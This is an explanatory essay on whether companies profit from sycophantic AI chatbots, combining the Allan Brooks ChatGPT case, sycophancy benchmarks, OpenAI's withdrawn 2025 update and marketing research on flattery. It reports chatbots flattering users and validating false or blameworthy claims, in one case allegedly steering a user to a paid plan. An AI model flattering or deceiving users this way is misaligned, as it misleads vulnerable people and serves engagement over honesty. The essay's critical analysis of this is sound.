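# Commercial incentives for flattering AI companions and assistants

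## What flattery means here, and how AI products make money

Chatbots built on large language models tend to praise their users and side with them more than the facts warrant, a tendency called sycophancy. In a study published in *Science*, researchers tested 11 leading AI systems and found sycophancy in all of them, to varying degrees, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). Most of these systems are commercial products, so critics suspect that flattery is profitable and that companies have a reason to keep it or even increase it.

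In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living outside Toronto who had never finished high school, asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to explain the number pi. The conversation drifted into physics, and Brooks floated a vague idea about numbers that change over time. ChatGPT's reply called it "revolutionary". Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and the answer was that he was "not even remotely crazy". Within a week, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times investigation, he had hit the limits of the free version and bought a $20-a-month subscription. He spent 300 hours over 21 days on the idea. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas for the newspaper and was not swayed by them. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, gives a more pointed version of the purchase, in which ChatGPT's own messages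 said that Brooks would need a paid plan to keep going and he complied at once. (Milton also gives a different plan and price, so the details remain unsettled.)

OpenAI gained a subscriber from that first reply, but it also had to supply Brooks with 300 hours of conversation for a flat fee, and he is now suing the company. One man's experience is not enough to tell whether OpenAI gains overall across ChatGPT's users, who numbered 700 million a week by August 2025. But it does raise the questions of whether the seller of a chatbot gains when the chatbot flatters, and whether the gain is large and visible enough to affect what the company builds.

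### Praise, agreement and endorsement

Flattery is praise given to please someone, whether or not it is deserved or sincere. Communication scholars usually include an ulterior motive in the definition. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes flattery between people as a strategic act aimed at material or social benefits, and contrasts it with AI flattery, which emerges from training data, objectives and design choices. A language model doesn't gain such benefits, so any ulterior motive belongs to the company behind it.

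Sycophancy, a broader term than flattery, is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. People often use the word for three behaviours without distinguishing between them.

- Praising the person. A user pitched a gag product, literal "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT's reply, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, credited the user with "an incredible instinct for balancing just enough absurdity".
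- Agreeing with a claim. A user writes "I think Nice is the capital of France", an example from Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, and the chatbot goes along with it.
- Endorsing an action. A user asks whether it was wrong to leave bags of trash on a tree branch in a park without bins. In the same paper, OpenAI's model GPT-4o answers, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable"; the human answer on Reddit blamed the user.

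Brooks got all three, often in the same message, but they can easily occur separately. For example, a chatbot can correct the user's geography and still compliment the curiosity behind the question. They also seem to be separate inside the models. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) found that researchers can turn sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise up or down independently.

The difference matters to a seller because users may not like all three equally. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure how people perceive sycophancy in a chatbot, and the answers fell into separate parts. Excitement was associated with a good impression of the chatbot and obsequiousness with a bad one, while uncritical agreement was neither good nor bad in itself. If paying customers react the same way, a company could earn money from one part of sycophancy and lose it on another.

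### Why two benchmarks disagree about Gemini

Single cases don't show how often chatbots flatter. Futurism reported that ChatGPT has also advised a user against quitting a job for a terrible business idea. To measure frequency, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule. The results depend a good deal on which behaviour the researchers choose to test.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy. Of these, 44 dealt with models openly giving way on a checkable fact. Only 12 dealt with open praise of the user's character, abilities or work, so flattery in the everyday sense is one of the less studied parts of the field. The review also reports conflicting benchmark results, with Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT.

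In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three models mathematical and medical questions, then disputed the answers with rebuttals that ranged from plain contradiction to a fabricated citation. They counted any change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, as sycophancy. Gemini-1.5-Pro had the highest rate, 62.47%, and ChatGPT the lowest, 56.71%.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for personal advice, with some prompts taken from Reddit posts in which the community had found the writer at fault. They measured how much more often each model validated the writer, hedged, or accepted the writer's framing than human respondents did. On these Reddit posts, GPT-4o's validation rate was 76 percentage points above the human rate, while Gemini-1.5-Flash's was 1 point below it.

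Ye and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks capture different behaviours under one name. That seems right, but part of the contradiction has simpler causes. The two teams tested different Gemini models, Pro and Flash, and the models' rates on SycEval differ by only about six points. SycEval's headline rate also includes cases where a model changed a wrong answer to a right one. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a rival test, objects that this gives warranted corrections the same label as caving in. Gemini had the lowest rate of right-to-wrong changes among the three models, 9.25%, which fits ELEPHANT's results fairly well.

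Gemini ranked as the "least sycophantic" model on ELEPHANT because it hedged less and challenged users' framing more. But on everyday advice questions, it validated users 52 percentage points more often than people did, slightly above the average of 50 for all 11 models. That validation is plausibly the kind of comfort a lonely customer would pay for.

Neither benchmark measures flattery separately. SycEval grades only correctness, so a right answer with unwarranted praise passes, as *FIGS* notes. ELEPHANT scores reassurance about the user's feelings and perspective but has no separate score for compliments. Researchers also lack a shared understanding of the term. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and individual ratings differed a lot, though 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem.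 Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference to the user, conveyed through the choice of language, averaged 0.21, close to neutral.

How the tester sets up the conversation also affects the result, as Brooks found with Gemini. By Milton's account, Brooks first described his theory in leading terms, and Gemini replied that such a thing, if viable, would be beyond genius. When he later asked in neutral terms, Gemini put the chances near zero. The New York Times journalists then gave parts of his ChatGPT conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which continued in the same vein and confirmed his breakthroughs. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, argues that each benchmark fixes the number of turns and the wording of the pushback without ever checking how much those choices affect the score.

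Using such scores as evidence about products calls for two further cautions. Researchers often test models through the API, the connection meant for software developers, while consumers use an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two for four major models and found different levels of social sycophancy. Results also go out of date quickly. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored successive Gemini models for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5 and found almost the same score for 2.0 Flash (1.43) and 3.0 Pro Preview (1.42), but sharply worse results for the 2.5 generation between them, and the Gemini 1.5 results are older than all of these.

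### Companions, assistants and who pays for them

An AI companion, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a general-purpose chatbot that people use mainly for information, advice and tasks. The distinction is blurry because users don't keep to it. Brooks had thought of ChatGPT as an enhanced search engine, but five days into the conversation about mathematics he was calling it Lawrence, after the British butler his friends joked he would one day hire.

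Money reaches the makers of these products in several ways, and a user's good mood is worth something different in each.

- With a subscription, the user pays a fixed fee per month or year, so the company needs the user to sign up and not to cancel. Extra hours of chat bring in nothing and cost computing power.
- With in-app purchases, the user pays separately for extras, such as a new look for a companion character or more messages.
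- With advertising, other companies pay to reach the user, and income tends to grow with the number of users and the time they spend.
- With a sales commission, a merchant pays the chatbot company a share when a recommendation ends in a purchase. ChatGPT gave Brooks Amazon links for laboratory equipment; under a commission deal, OpenAI would have earned a little on each order.
- With a business contract, an employer or a software developer pays, and the person in the conversation is not the customer. Brooks's access to Gemini came this way, through his job.

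Companies cannot directly measure how much users like a chatbot, so they track substitutes. Daily users are the number of people who open the product on a given day. Retention is the share of users who still use it after a given time, say 30 days. Session length is how long a person stays in one sitting, and ratings are users' verdicts on replies, typically a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These measures can move in different directions. Andrea Vallone, then a safety research lead at OpenAI, told the New York Times that the company optimises ChatGPT for retention and not for engagement (how often, how long and how actively people use a product), meaning that it wants people to return regularly without staying for hours on end.

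These usage counts also don't record why someone came back. Longreads (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, on how a person slowly going insane looks to a corporation: "It looks like an additional monthly user." His jibe accurately describes what a usage count records, but it doesn't prove anything about what companies do with their figures.

### The chain the claim needs

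The claim that companies profit from flattery, and that the profit keeps chatbots flattering, has five links.

1. Flattery raises liking. Users think better of a chatbot that praises them than of one that does not, perhaps even when they can tell the praise is cheap.
2. Liking raises use or spending. People can enjoy a compliment and still close the app.
3. Companies can detect the effect. The usual tool is an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do.
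4. Training or product choices respond. Someone, or some automatic process, has to act on the measurement.
5. Nothing outweighs the gain. Lawsuits, bad press, computing costs, and customers who leave because they want honest answers all count on the other side.

If any of the five links fails, the claim is weaker, and the claim as a whole can be doubtful even when each link looks plausible. For example, if each link had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about 33% (0.8^5).

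Flattery is profitable if it makes users like a chatbot more, if that increases use or spending, and if no larger cost cancels the gain. But the profit shapes the product only if the company detects the effect and responds to it. A company could make money from flattery it had never noticed, and then removing the profit would not change how the chatbot talks. A model can also learn to flatter because the people who rated its answers liked compliments, whether or not any revenue depends on it.

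A company can end up with a flattering chatbot without anyone wanting one. It intends to flatter if its staff decide that replies should be more complimentary because compliments sell. It selects for flattery if it tries two versions, keeps the one that users rate higher or return to more often, and that version happens to flatter more. OpenAI described the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025 in terms that fit selection. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model aimed to please users "in ways that were not intended". OpenAI also said it had put too much weight on short-term signals such as thumbs-up ratings, VentureBeat reported.

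The distinction between design and selection affects which remedies would work. A rule against designing a chatbot to flatter would not stop selection from producing flattery, because nobody in that process designs the chatbot to flatter. The company would have to change what it measures and rewards. The distinction also affects blame, though less clearly. "We did not intend it" is a much weaker defence once a company has seen that flattery raises its figures and releases the flattering version anyway.

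## What buyers do when they notice a sales motive

Flattery should do little to raise liking when the flatterer has something to sell. Shoppers know that a clerk who says a jacket suits them wants to sell it, and marketing researchers have studied how shoppers respond to such motives since the 1990s. Most of this research concerns advertisements and human salespeople, so it applies only indirectly to chatbots.

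### The persuasion knowledge model

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. In their model, an agent tries to persuade a target, who can draw on three kinds of knowledge.

- Topic knowledge is what the target believes about the product or issue. A shopper may know that the jacket is a size too large.
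- Agent knowledge is what the target believes about the persuader's character, abilities and goals, for example that this clerk works on commission.
- Persuasion knowledge is what the target believes about persuasion itself: which tactics sellers use, why they use them, how well they work and whether they are fair.

People who know little about a topic rely more on their persuasion knowledge, according to Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*. Allan Brooks was in that position when ChatGPT praised his mathematics. He could not check the mathematics himself, so he could judge the praise only by considering why a chatbot would call an idea revolutionary.

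Friestad and Wright use the term "change of meaning" for what happens when a target first recognises a remark as a tactic. A shopper who had taken "that colour suits you" as information about the colour now takes it mainly as information about the clerk, and responds differently. People learn to recognise tactics over a lifetime. After several salespeople have stressed how much they have in common with a customer, the customer may conclude that this is something salespeople do. Children mostly take such behaviour at face value until they are about 11.

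A shopper who mistakes a sincere compliment for a sales tactic will treat it as one. Shoppers who recognize a tactic don't always resist it, because they have goals of their own and may put up with a sales pitch to get the clerk's help.

### When a motive comes to mind

People who know about sales tactics can still fail to think of them at the right moment. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that whether people use what they know depends on how readily a selling motive comes to mind (accessibility) and how much attention they have to spare (cognitive capacity).

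Attention matters because people seem to judge others in two steps. When a clerk says something nice, people first form the automatic impression that the clerk is nice. It then takes effort to correct that impression by considering that the clerk wants a sale. A customer who is busy listening, answering and choosing a product may never get to the second step, while someone who is only watching has attention left for it.

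Campbell and Kirmani tested this by comparing busy customers with unbusy observers. According to Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, the salesperson flattered the customer either before the purchase, when the motive was obvious, or after it, when the motive was less obvious. The results matched the prediction.

| | Busy customer | Unbusy observer |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery before the purchase | Suspects a sales motive | Suspects a sales motive |
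| Flattery after the purchase | Less likely to suspect one, and finds the salesperson more sincere than the observer does | More likely to suspect one |

In further experiments testing this explanation, busy customers became more suspicious when researchers first prompted them to think about persuasion motives in a context unrelated to the sale. Even observers who were not busy could fail to become suspicious when researchers prompted them to think about other ideas instead. General knowledge of sales tactics did not have the same effect as thinking about motives.

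These extra experiments are important because customers and observers differ in more than how busy they are. Customers may simply enjoy the compliment, while observers may envy them. In an experiment described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016), observers reacted worse when the flattered customer was similar to themselves, as would be expected if they were envious. The university's researchers also concluded that observers dislike even sincere flattery of others. Envy may well explain some of the observers' harshness in Campbell and Kirmani's results, but it doesn't explain why customers became as suspicious as observers once the motive was obvious, or why a reminder of motives changed the customers' judgement.

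Kirmani and Zhu's *Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, which reports three studies, found that people intent on avoiding mistakes are more likely to suspect an ulterior motive.

### Suspicion after the sale

Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke (2007) found that customers were wary of a clerk's compliments even after paying, when Campbell and Kirmani would expect them to be fairly relaxed. The 2007 study, which Chan (2006) describes in *Christmas Clerks Beware*, involved 102 students (37 men and 65 women) at a sunglasses kiosk in the University of British Columbia's student union. Some heard three compliments from the clerk before buying, including "I think they look good on you", others heard the same compliments after buying, and the rest got ordinary chat with no flattery. Everyone then rated the clerk's trustworthiness, among other things, in a questionnaire.

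Buyers distrusted the flattering clerk even when the compliment came too late to help the sale. In Main's (2004) thesis on the same question, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, people who read about a sale in a written scenario reacted badly to flattery before the purchase, which was reasonable given the motive. They also reacted badly to flattery after it, more than the situation justified, which Main calls the sinister attribution error. Real shoppers distinguished even less between flattery before and after the purchase, and responded simply to whether the clerk had flattered them. In another field experiment, the clerk gave a negative evaluation before the flattery, which could have made the praise more credible, but it helped only slightly.

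The two sets of findings are partly compatible, because Campbell and Kirmani compared customers with observers, while Main and colleagues compared flattered customers with unflattered ones. A customer can be less suspicious than an observer without being trusting. It is harder to explain why the timing made so little difference to real shoppers. Suspicion of salespeople may be partly a habit, which needs no spare attention. Ray (2007), in *Suspicious minds*, quotes Darke as saying that people are "programmed to assume the worst". Salespeople's reputation fits this view. Chan cites a 2003 survey in which only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 9% for national politicians and 33% for auto mechanics.

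In *Rose-colored glasses* (2012), Andrew Wilson and Peter Darke found that people who believe the world is just trust salespeople more than other consumers do, but only after making a purchase. A compliment after the sale could therefore reassure one customer and irritate another.

The kiosk study shows that praise can make customers trust a clerk less. It doesn't support the conclusion Dahl and Darke both reached, that flattery does little to close a sale, because everyone who filled in the questionnaire had already bought sunglasses. A chatbot company could likewise keep a subscriber who distrusts its chatbot's compliments.

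### Discounting and backfire

The persuasion knowledge model predicts that people who recognise flattery as a tactic will discount it, and that it may backfire. Suppose shoppers rate a clerk's trustworthiness at 5 out of 10 if the clerk merely chats, and at 7 if the clerk gives a compliment they believe. If they recognise the compliment as a tactic and rate the clerk at 5, they have discounted it. If they rate the clerk at 4, the compliment has backfired, and the clerk would have done better just to chat. The sunglasses buyers' reaction looks like a backfire.

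The damage can also spread to other sellers. Darke and Robin Ritchie found that a deceptive advertisement made people respond worse to later advertisements, including those from other sources. Ray reports that the effect was still present 24 hours later. If chatbots work similarly, one company's flattery could make users more sceptical of a competitor's honest praise. The study did not involve chatbots.

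*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2021) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools many studies of the persuasion knowledge model. A narrower one, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, covers cases in which audiences learn that a company has paid for what they are reading or watching. Across 61 papers, disclosure made attitudes to the brand less favourable, as the model predicts. But a sponsored article is very different from a personal compliment, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect of recognised flattery would be.

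Thinking about persuasion can also make a seller more believable, if the seller uses a tactic that people regard as credible. Even when buyers discount flattery, they may not discount it fully. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found that a favourable gut reaction to a flattering store can outlast the more sceptical considered judgement, as HKUST (2010) reports.

### Who is selling when a chatbot pays a compliment?

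Applying the model to chatbots requires assumptions about who the agent is, whether the motive is visible and how busy the user is. The answers below are inferences from research on human sellers.

A shop clerk who compliments a customer also has an interest in the sale. When a chatbot pays the compliment, only the company behind it has that interest. Du and colleagues point out that an AI system also has no fixed social role, so a user may treat it as an assistant, an expert or a confidant, sometimes within one conversation. How users apply persuasion knowledge depends on whom they believe to be the agent. A user who sees only a machine with nothing to gain will probably be slow to suspect a motive, while one who thinks about the company's subscription income has an obvious motive to consider. This would be true even if the company never intended its chatbot to flatter.

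No sale is in progress during most of a conversation with a chatbot. The closest comparison is flattery after a purchase, where Campbell and Kirmani would expect busy customers to be less suspicious and Main and colleagues would expect customers to be suspicious anyway. A subscription doesn't fit this comparison exactly, because a customer who has paid for this month can still cancel before the next, so the company has a sales motive throughout. Users may see little to remind them of that motive until a usage limit or an upgrade offer appears. Habitual distrust of salespeople may not help them much either if they don't think of a chatbot as one.

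It is also unclear how mentally busy a chatbot user is. Typing is less demanding than talking to a clerk in that the user can stop and reread a reply before answering. But Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day with the chatbot, and someone that absorbed may not ask why the replies are so admiring. Usually no less busy observer is there to ask for them. Du and colleagues note that human flattery often has bystanders who can ridicule it, whereas AI flattery typically takes place in private.

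Researchers could test these guesses by showing the same flattering reply to people in the middle of a conversation and to others who only read the transcript, with an upgrade offer visible to half of each group. If Campbell and Kirmani's findings carry over, the offer should affect the people in the conversation more than the readers.

### How ChatGPT users detect and explain flattery

Some users discuss their chatbot's behaviour publicly. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members and no affiliation with OpenAI. They searched it with 73 keywords and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users from July to December 2025. They read posts and comments to identify themes, then used word lists to estimate how common some themes were.

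Users described several ways of detecting sycophancy:

- They noticed stock praise, such as "Absolutely phenomenal question", at the start of replies regardless of what they had asked.
- They tested ChatGPT with material whose quality they already knew. One startup founder suggested weak business ideas on purpose and got support for all of them.
- They compared its answers with those of other chatbots, earlier versions of ChatGPT, search results or books.
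- They asked the same thing in different ways and saw the answer change to suit the wording.

Noticing stock praise is close to what Friestad and Wright meant by persuasion knowledge. The other methods take more effort, and some require topic knowledge. The founder's test works only for someone who can recognise a weak business idea, so it would have been little help to Brooks with his mathematics.

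Users disagreed about why ChatGPT flatters. Some blamed training, in particular reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model using people's ratings of its replies. They argued that raters prefer answers that agree with them. Others thought the flattery was a business decision to keep people engaged and attract subscribers. One cited the standing instruction for OpenAI's GPT-4o to "match the user's vibe", though an instruction about tone is weak evidence of a plan to make money from praise. A third group blamed users, either because the chatbot reflects what they put into it or because their collective taste for affirmation shapes how it behaves.

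The available figures don't show how users divide among these explanations. Noshin and colleagues give a percentage only for the training explanation, about 0.05% of the discussion, which would be roughly 70 posts and comments if it refers to the whole collection. They say that "many" users suspected a business decision, and they give no figure for blaming users.

How users explain the praise could affect how they respond to it. If they blame a business decision, they see the company as responsible and know its motive, so the model would predict that they distrust it. Users who blame training may see the praise as a defect and find it annoying without feeling manipulated. Noshin and colleagues did not test whether the groups behaved differently.

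Some users who noticed the flattery skipped the compliments and read only the substance, which is the simplest form of discounting. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic. Kirmani and Campbell had earlier found that shoppers similarly direct salespeople towards what they need, as well as guarding against them. Other users moved to a competing chatbot or stopped using AI for personal conversations. One lost all motivation for a project after concluding that their confidence in it had rested on flattery. These last reactions could cost a company money, but the study doesn't estimate how many people cancelled a subscription.

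Many users liked the behaviour. Positive sentiment made up about 9.96% of the discussion and negative sentiment about 9.46%. Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation valued the affirmation as emotional support, and a few compared it to established methods in psychotherapy. They still valued it even though they recognised that ChatGPT was unusually affirming, which counts against any simple prediction that flattery fails once people recognise it.

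All of these percentages are rough. Noshin and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the general population. Their keywords included "conversation", "letter" and "press", which could bring in unrelated discussion, and word lists are poor at detecting sarcasm. People who have never noticed the flattery also have little reason to post about it. The study is therefore good evidence that some users detect sycophancy, and of how they do it, but it cannot show what share of ChatGPT's users do.

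## Why insincere flattery still works on people who see through it

Some of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study knew that ChatGPT was unusually affirming and valued the affirmation anyway. *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), by the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, reported a related result for a shop's advertising. Participants recognised the flattery as a sales tactic and discounted it, but they still had a favourable reaction to the shop, and this reaction seemed to influence which shop they chose three days later.

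The paper's title is too loose, because the flattery worked on participants' quick reactions but largely failed on their considered judgements, which fell once they took the sales motive into account. A company can profit from such flattery only if quick reactions influence what people buy.

### Two attitudes to the same shop

Psychologists used to treat an attitude as something a person is aware of and can report in a questionnaire. *“Worse but Ours,” or “Better but Theirs?”*, a paper on consumers' preference for domestic products, recounts how some psychologists proposed in the 1990s that a person can hold a conscious and an unconscious attitude to the same thing at once. In this theory of dual attitudes, the explicit attitude is the considered judgement people report after correcting for things such as a sales motive. The implicit attitude is the quick, automatic reaction, which can persist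 after that correction.

Suppose a leaflet compliments a reader's dress sense. The reader is pleased and at first would give the shop 7 out of 10. Then the reader remembers that the shop wants to sell clothes and has printed the same words for everyone, and lowers the rating to 5. The persuasion knowledge model also predicts this correction. Chan and Sengupta argue that the first reaction "continues to coexist with the discounted evaluation", according to their abstract in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*. The reader now has both ratings, and the 7 can still guide a decision made in a hurry or after the reasons for the 5 have faded from memory.

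### The leaflet experiments

Chan and Sengupta gave students a leaflet and asked them to imagine that a clothing store had sent it, according to Harvard Business Review's *Why Flattery is Effective* (2010). The leaflet called them stylish and chic and asked them to shop at the store. The students knew that the compliment wasn't meant for them personally, and Sengupta told the magazine that its obviousness was "over the top". One of the studies involved 55 students and a fictional department store, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*.

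The researchers measured liking by asking the students to evaluate the leaflet and the store. Some students had only five seconds per question, a limit meant to capture their implicit attitude, while others had no time limit. HKUST reports that the hurried students rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more positively.

That comparison alone can't show that flattery made anyone like the store more, because both groups had read the same compliments and people in a hurry may give kinder answers. Showing that requires a comparison with people who had read no compliments. Harvard Business Review reports that the flattered students had more positive implicit attitudes to the store than participants who hadn't seen the leaflet.

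Three days later the researchers asked the students again about their attitudes to the store, and how likely they thought they were to shop there and join its club. The implicit attitudes predicted these intentions better than the explicit ones did, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*. This doesn't establish that the leaflet increased the intentions, because hurried ratings could show which students were keenest on the store even if the leaflet had made no difference to how keen they were on average. Medical Economics' *Flattery Will Get You Everywhere* (2010) comes closer to reporting an increase. It reports that the students rated the store higher after the flattering message, both when they had little time to think and when the researchers asked a few days later.

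In another experiment, participants saw leaflets from two stores, only one of which flattered them, and then chose a coupon for one of the stores. Some chose immediately, while the compliment and the reasons for distrusting it were both fresh. The rest chose three days later. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose after the delay.

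If the two stores were otherwise equally attractive, 50% would mean no preference. The immediate choice of 54% therefore suggests that people discounted the flattery almost completely, but not that it backfired, which would have pushed the share below half. The 80% figure is the main evidence that flattery can affect behaviour after people have seen through it, and it is a large effect for a single leaflet. The two figures come from different people, so the experiment doesn't show individuals changing their minds.

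Chan and Sengupta also tested whether the favourable reaction would last after participants read about the store's drawbacks, such as high prices and a restricted range of clothes. Their explicit attitudes worsened, but their implicit attitudes did not. A chatbot company might benefit in a similar way if a user reads about the product's faults and agrees with the criticism but still feels warmly towards the product. However, the researchers measured evaluations, stated intentions and a choice between coupons, not actual spending.

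The American Marketing Association advises marketers and salespeople to use compliments in person as well as in print, even with customers they hardly know. The leaflet experiments tested printed flattery, so they can't support the advice about complimenting customers in person. The sunglasses study by Main, Dahl and Darke counts against that advice, because buyers trusted a flattering clerk less than one who only chatted.

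### Self-affirmation as a defence

Chan and Sengupta suspected that flattery works because people want to think well of themselves. To test this, they asked some participants to write about a trait they valued in themselves before reading the leaflet, and others to write about an aspect of their personality they wanted to change. If the explanation is right, the first group should need the compliment less and the second group should need it more.

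The results fitted the explanation. Self-criticism strengthened the effect of flattery on implicit attitudes, and self-affirmation weakened it. It is less certain that self-affirmation removed the effect completely. HKUST states that the self-affirmed participants "were not affected by flattery", but its evidence is that they rated the store lower than people who hadn't done the exercise. That shows the effect was reduced, but to show it was eliminated, their ratings would have to match those of people who had read no flattery. Scientific American more cautiously writes that self-affirmation "tempered" the effect.

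Self-affirmation acts earlier than recognising the tactic does, by making the compliment less welcome. The participants had recognised the tactic anyway, and this had not changed their first reaction. But self-affirmation is rather impractical, since a chatbot user would have to do it before the praise arrives, perhaps several times a day, and would have to see a need for protection.

If self-criticism has the same effect on chatbot users, flattery will work best on people who feel bad about themselves. This would matter most for AI companions, whose makers sell them for emotional support and so probably attract many such people. If feeling good about oneself weakens flattery, the first compliment of the day might also weaken the second, though the experiments did not test this.

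### Why people accept praise

The Dutch psychologist Roos Vonk gave a similar explanation in a 2002 paper, *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*. According to the summary of this line of research in *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023), people like those who flatter them because they want to believe the good things they hear about themselves. Most people already have a fairly positive view of themselves, so a compliment seems accurate to them. For example, a shopper who thinks they dress well has little reason to question a clerk's motives for saying so.

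Flattery is one form of ingratiation, which means behaving in a certain way to be liked. Other forms include doing favours, showing interest and expressing agreement, so ingratiation covers much of what people call sycophancy in a chatbot. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Vonk describes how neither side has much reason to examine what is going on. The target enjoys the praise, while the flatterer often isn't aware of flattering and may feel that the two of them simply get along well.

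Onlookers usually notice ingratiation quickly, especially when the flatterer depends on the target, as an employee depends on a boss. They can see the same motive as the target but don't get the pleasure of being flattered. This also helps explain the gap Campbell and Kirmani found between busy customers and unbusy observers. Customers may be too busy to suspect a motive, but they may also prefer not to look for one.

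Reciprocity is another reason people accept praise. They find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and Rogers and colleagues note that a compliment can make its target feel indebted and want to repay it with a favour. Self-esteem and reciprocity are hard to separate in a conversation between people. The leaflet experiments point more towards self-esteem, since writing about a valued trait changed the effect and an impersonal leaflet creates little sense of debt.

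In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti favour reciprocity as the explanation. They asked 63 Italian university students to read a speech by an imaginary candidate for student representative. Some read a version with a sentence claiming that the candidate had always valued the students of their department. These students rated the candidate higher than students who read the speech without it. They were no less suspicious of the candidate's motives and had not thought about the speech any more deeply, so the researchers concluded that they were returning the candidate's goodwill. However, suspicion was low in all groups, so this is evidence about flattery that people mostly believed.

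*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) is a meta-analysis of studies on how people judge those who ingratiate themselves. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance ratings and a significantly stronger one on liking. Both effects varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, whether the person judging was the target or an observer, and whether the target was a superior, a subordinate or an equal.

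If the difference between liking and performance carries over to chatbots, flattery would make users fond of a chatbot without doing much to convince them that it is good at its job. That could be enough for the maker of a companion, since fondness is a large part of what the customer pays for. It would be worth less to the maker of an assistant whose customers mainly want correct answers or working code.

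### Bystanders who buy

Flattery can also affect people who overhear it. In *Observing flattery* (2013), Chan and Sengupta applied the dual-attitudes theory to shoppers who see a salesperson compliment another customer. They expected these observers to show the opposite pattern from people who are flattered themselves. An observer's immediate reaction to the salesperson would be negative, because observers compare themselves with the customer and feel envy, but their considered opinion could be positive if the compliment seemed sincere.

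In the four experiments, observers who thought the compliment sincere felt benign envy, which makes people want to improve themselves. Those who thought it insincere felt malicious envy, which makes people want to harm the person they envy. Both kinds of envy frustrated observers, which led them to dislike both the salesperson and the flattered customer. HKUST reports that this dislike appeared in observers' quick reactions but not in their considered ones.

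The envy could still help the store. Participants who had observed flattery were more willing to choose a stylish, expensive pair of jeans over a cheaper, less stylish pair, which let them feel fashionable too. This was especially likely when some time passed between the compliment and the decision. The researchers argue that by then, hostility towards the salesperson no longer affected the purchase.

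A delay helped the seller in both sets of experiments, but Chan and Sengupta explain it differently in each. In the coupon experiment, the quick reaction to the store was warm and gained influence as the considered judgement faded. In the jeans experiment, the quick reaction to the salesperson was hostile and lost influence over time, while the wish to look stylish remained. The explanations are compatible, since a shopper can dislike a salesperson and still want to look stylish. But a theory that allows a first reaction either to last or to fade is hard to disprove unless it specifies in advance which will happen.

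Bystanders responded more favorably in Cavazza and Guidetti's second experiment, which recruited 175 students and had an imaginary political candidate praise either university students or farmers. Praise for either group improved the students' ratings of the candidate. This seems to contradict the finding about envy, but these were ordinary ratings, and Chan and Sengupta allow that considered opinions of sincere flattery can be positive. Students may also feel little rivalry with farmers. Collecting hurried answers and praising a group more similar to the students would be a better test of the envy explanation.

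Giving in to flattery can also make a person look bad to bystanders. Across seven main and six supplementary studies with 4,612 participants, Rogers and colleagues found that leaders who granted favours to flatterers often appeared naive, and that observers therefore thought them less competent. Chatbot conversations are mostly private, so a user who pays for more compliments will seldom be judged this way. Overheard praise and the envy it causes should also be rare, except when users share their conversations.

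### What a five-second answer measures

The claim that flattery leaves an implicit attitude depends heavily on the five-second limit. HKUST's digest describes implicit attitudes as outside a person's awareness, but someone who rates a store in five seconds is aware of giving the rating. Five seconds is also long enough to think "they only want my money", even if it is too short to decide how much that matters.

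Attitude researchers classify hurried self-reports inconsistently. *Understanding and Using the Brief Implicit Association Test*, a guide to a widely used test of implicit attitudes, lists them among the implicit measures but also calls them "a direct measure with time pressure". *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* objects more broadly that direct and indirect measures don't map neatly onto controlled thinking and automatic reactions. On this view, a difference between hurried and unhurried answers is real, but it doesn't show that people have two separate attitudes.

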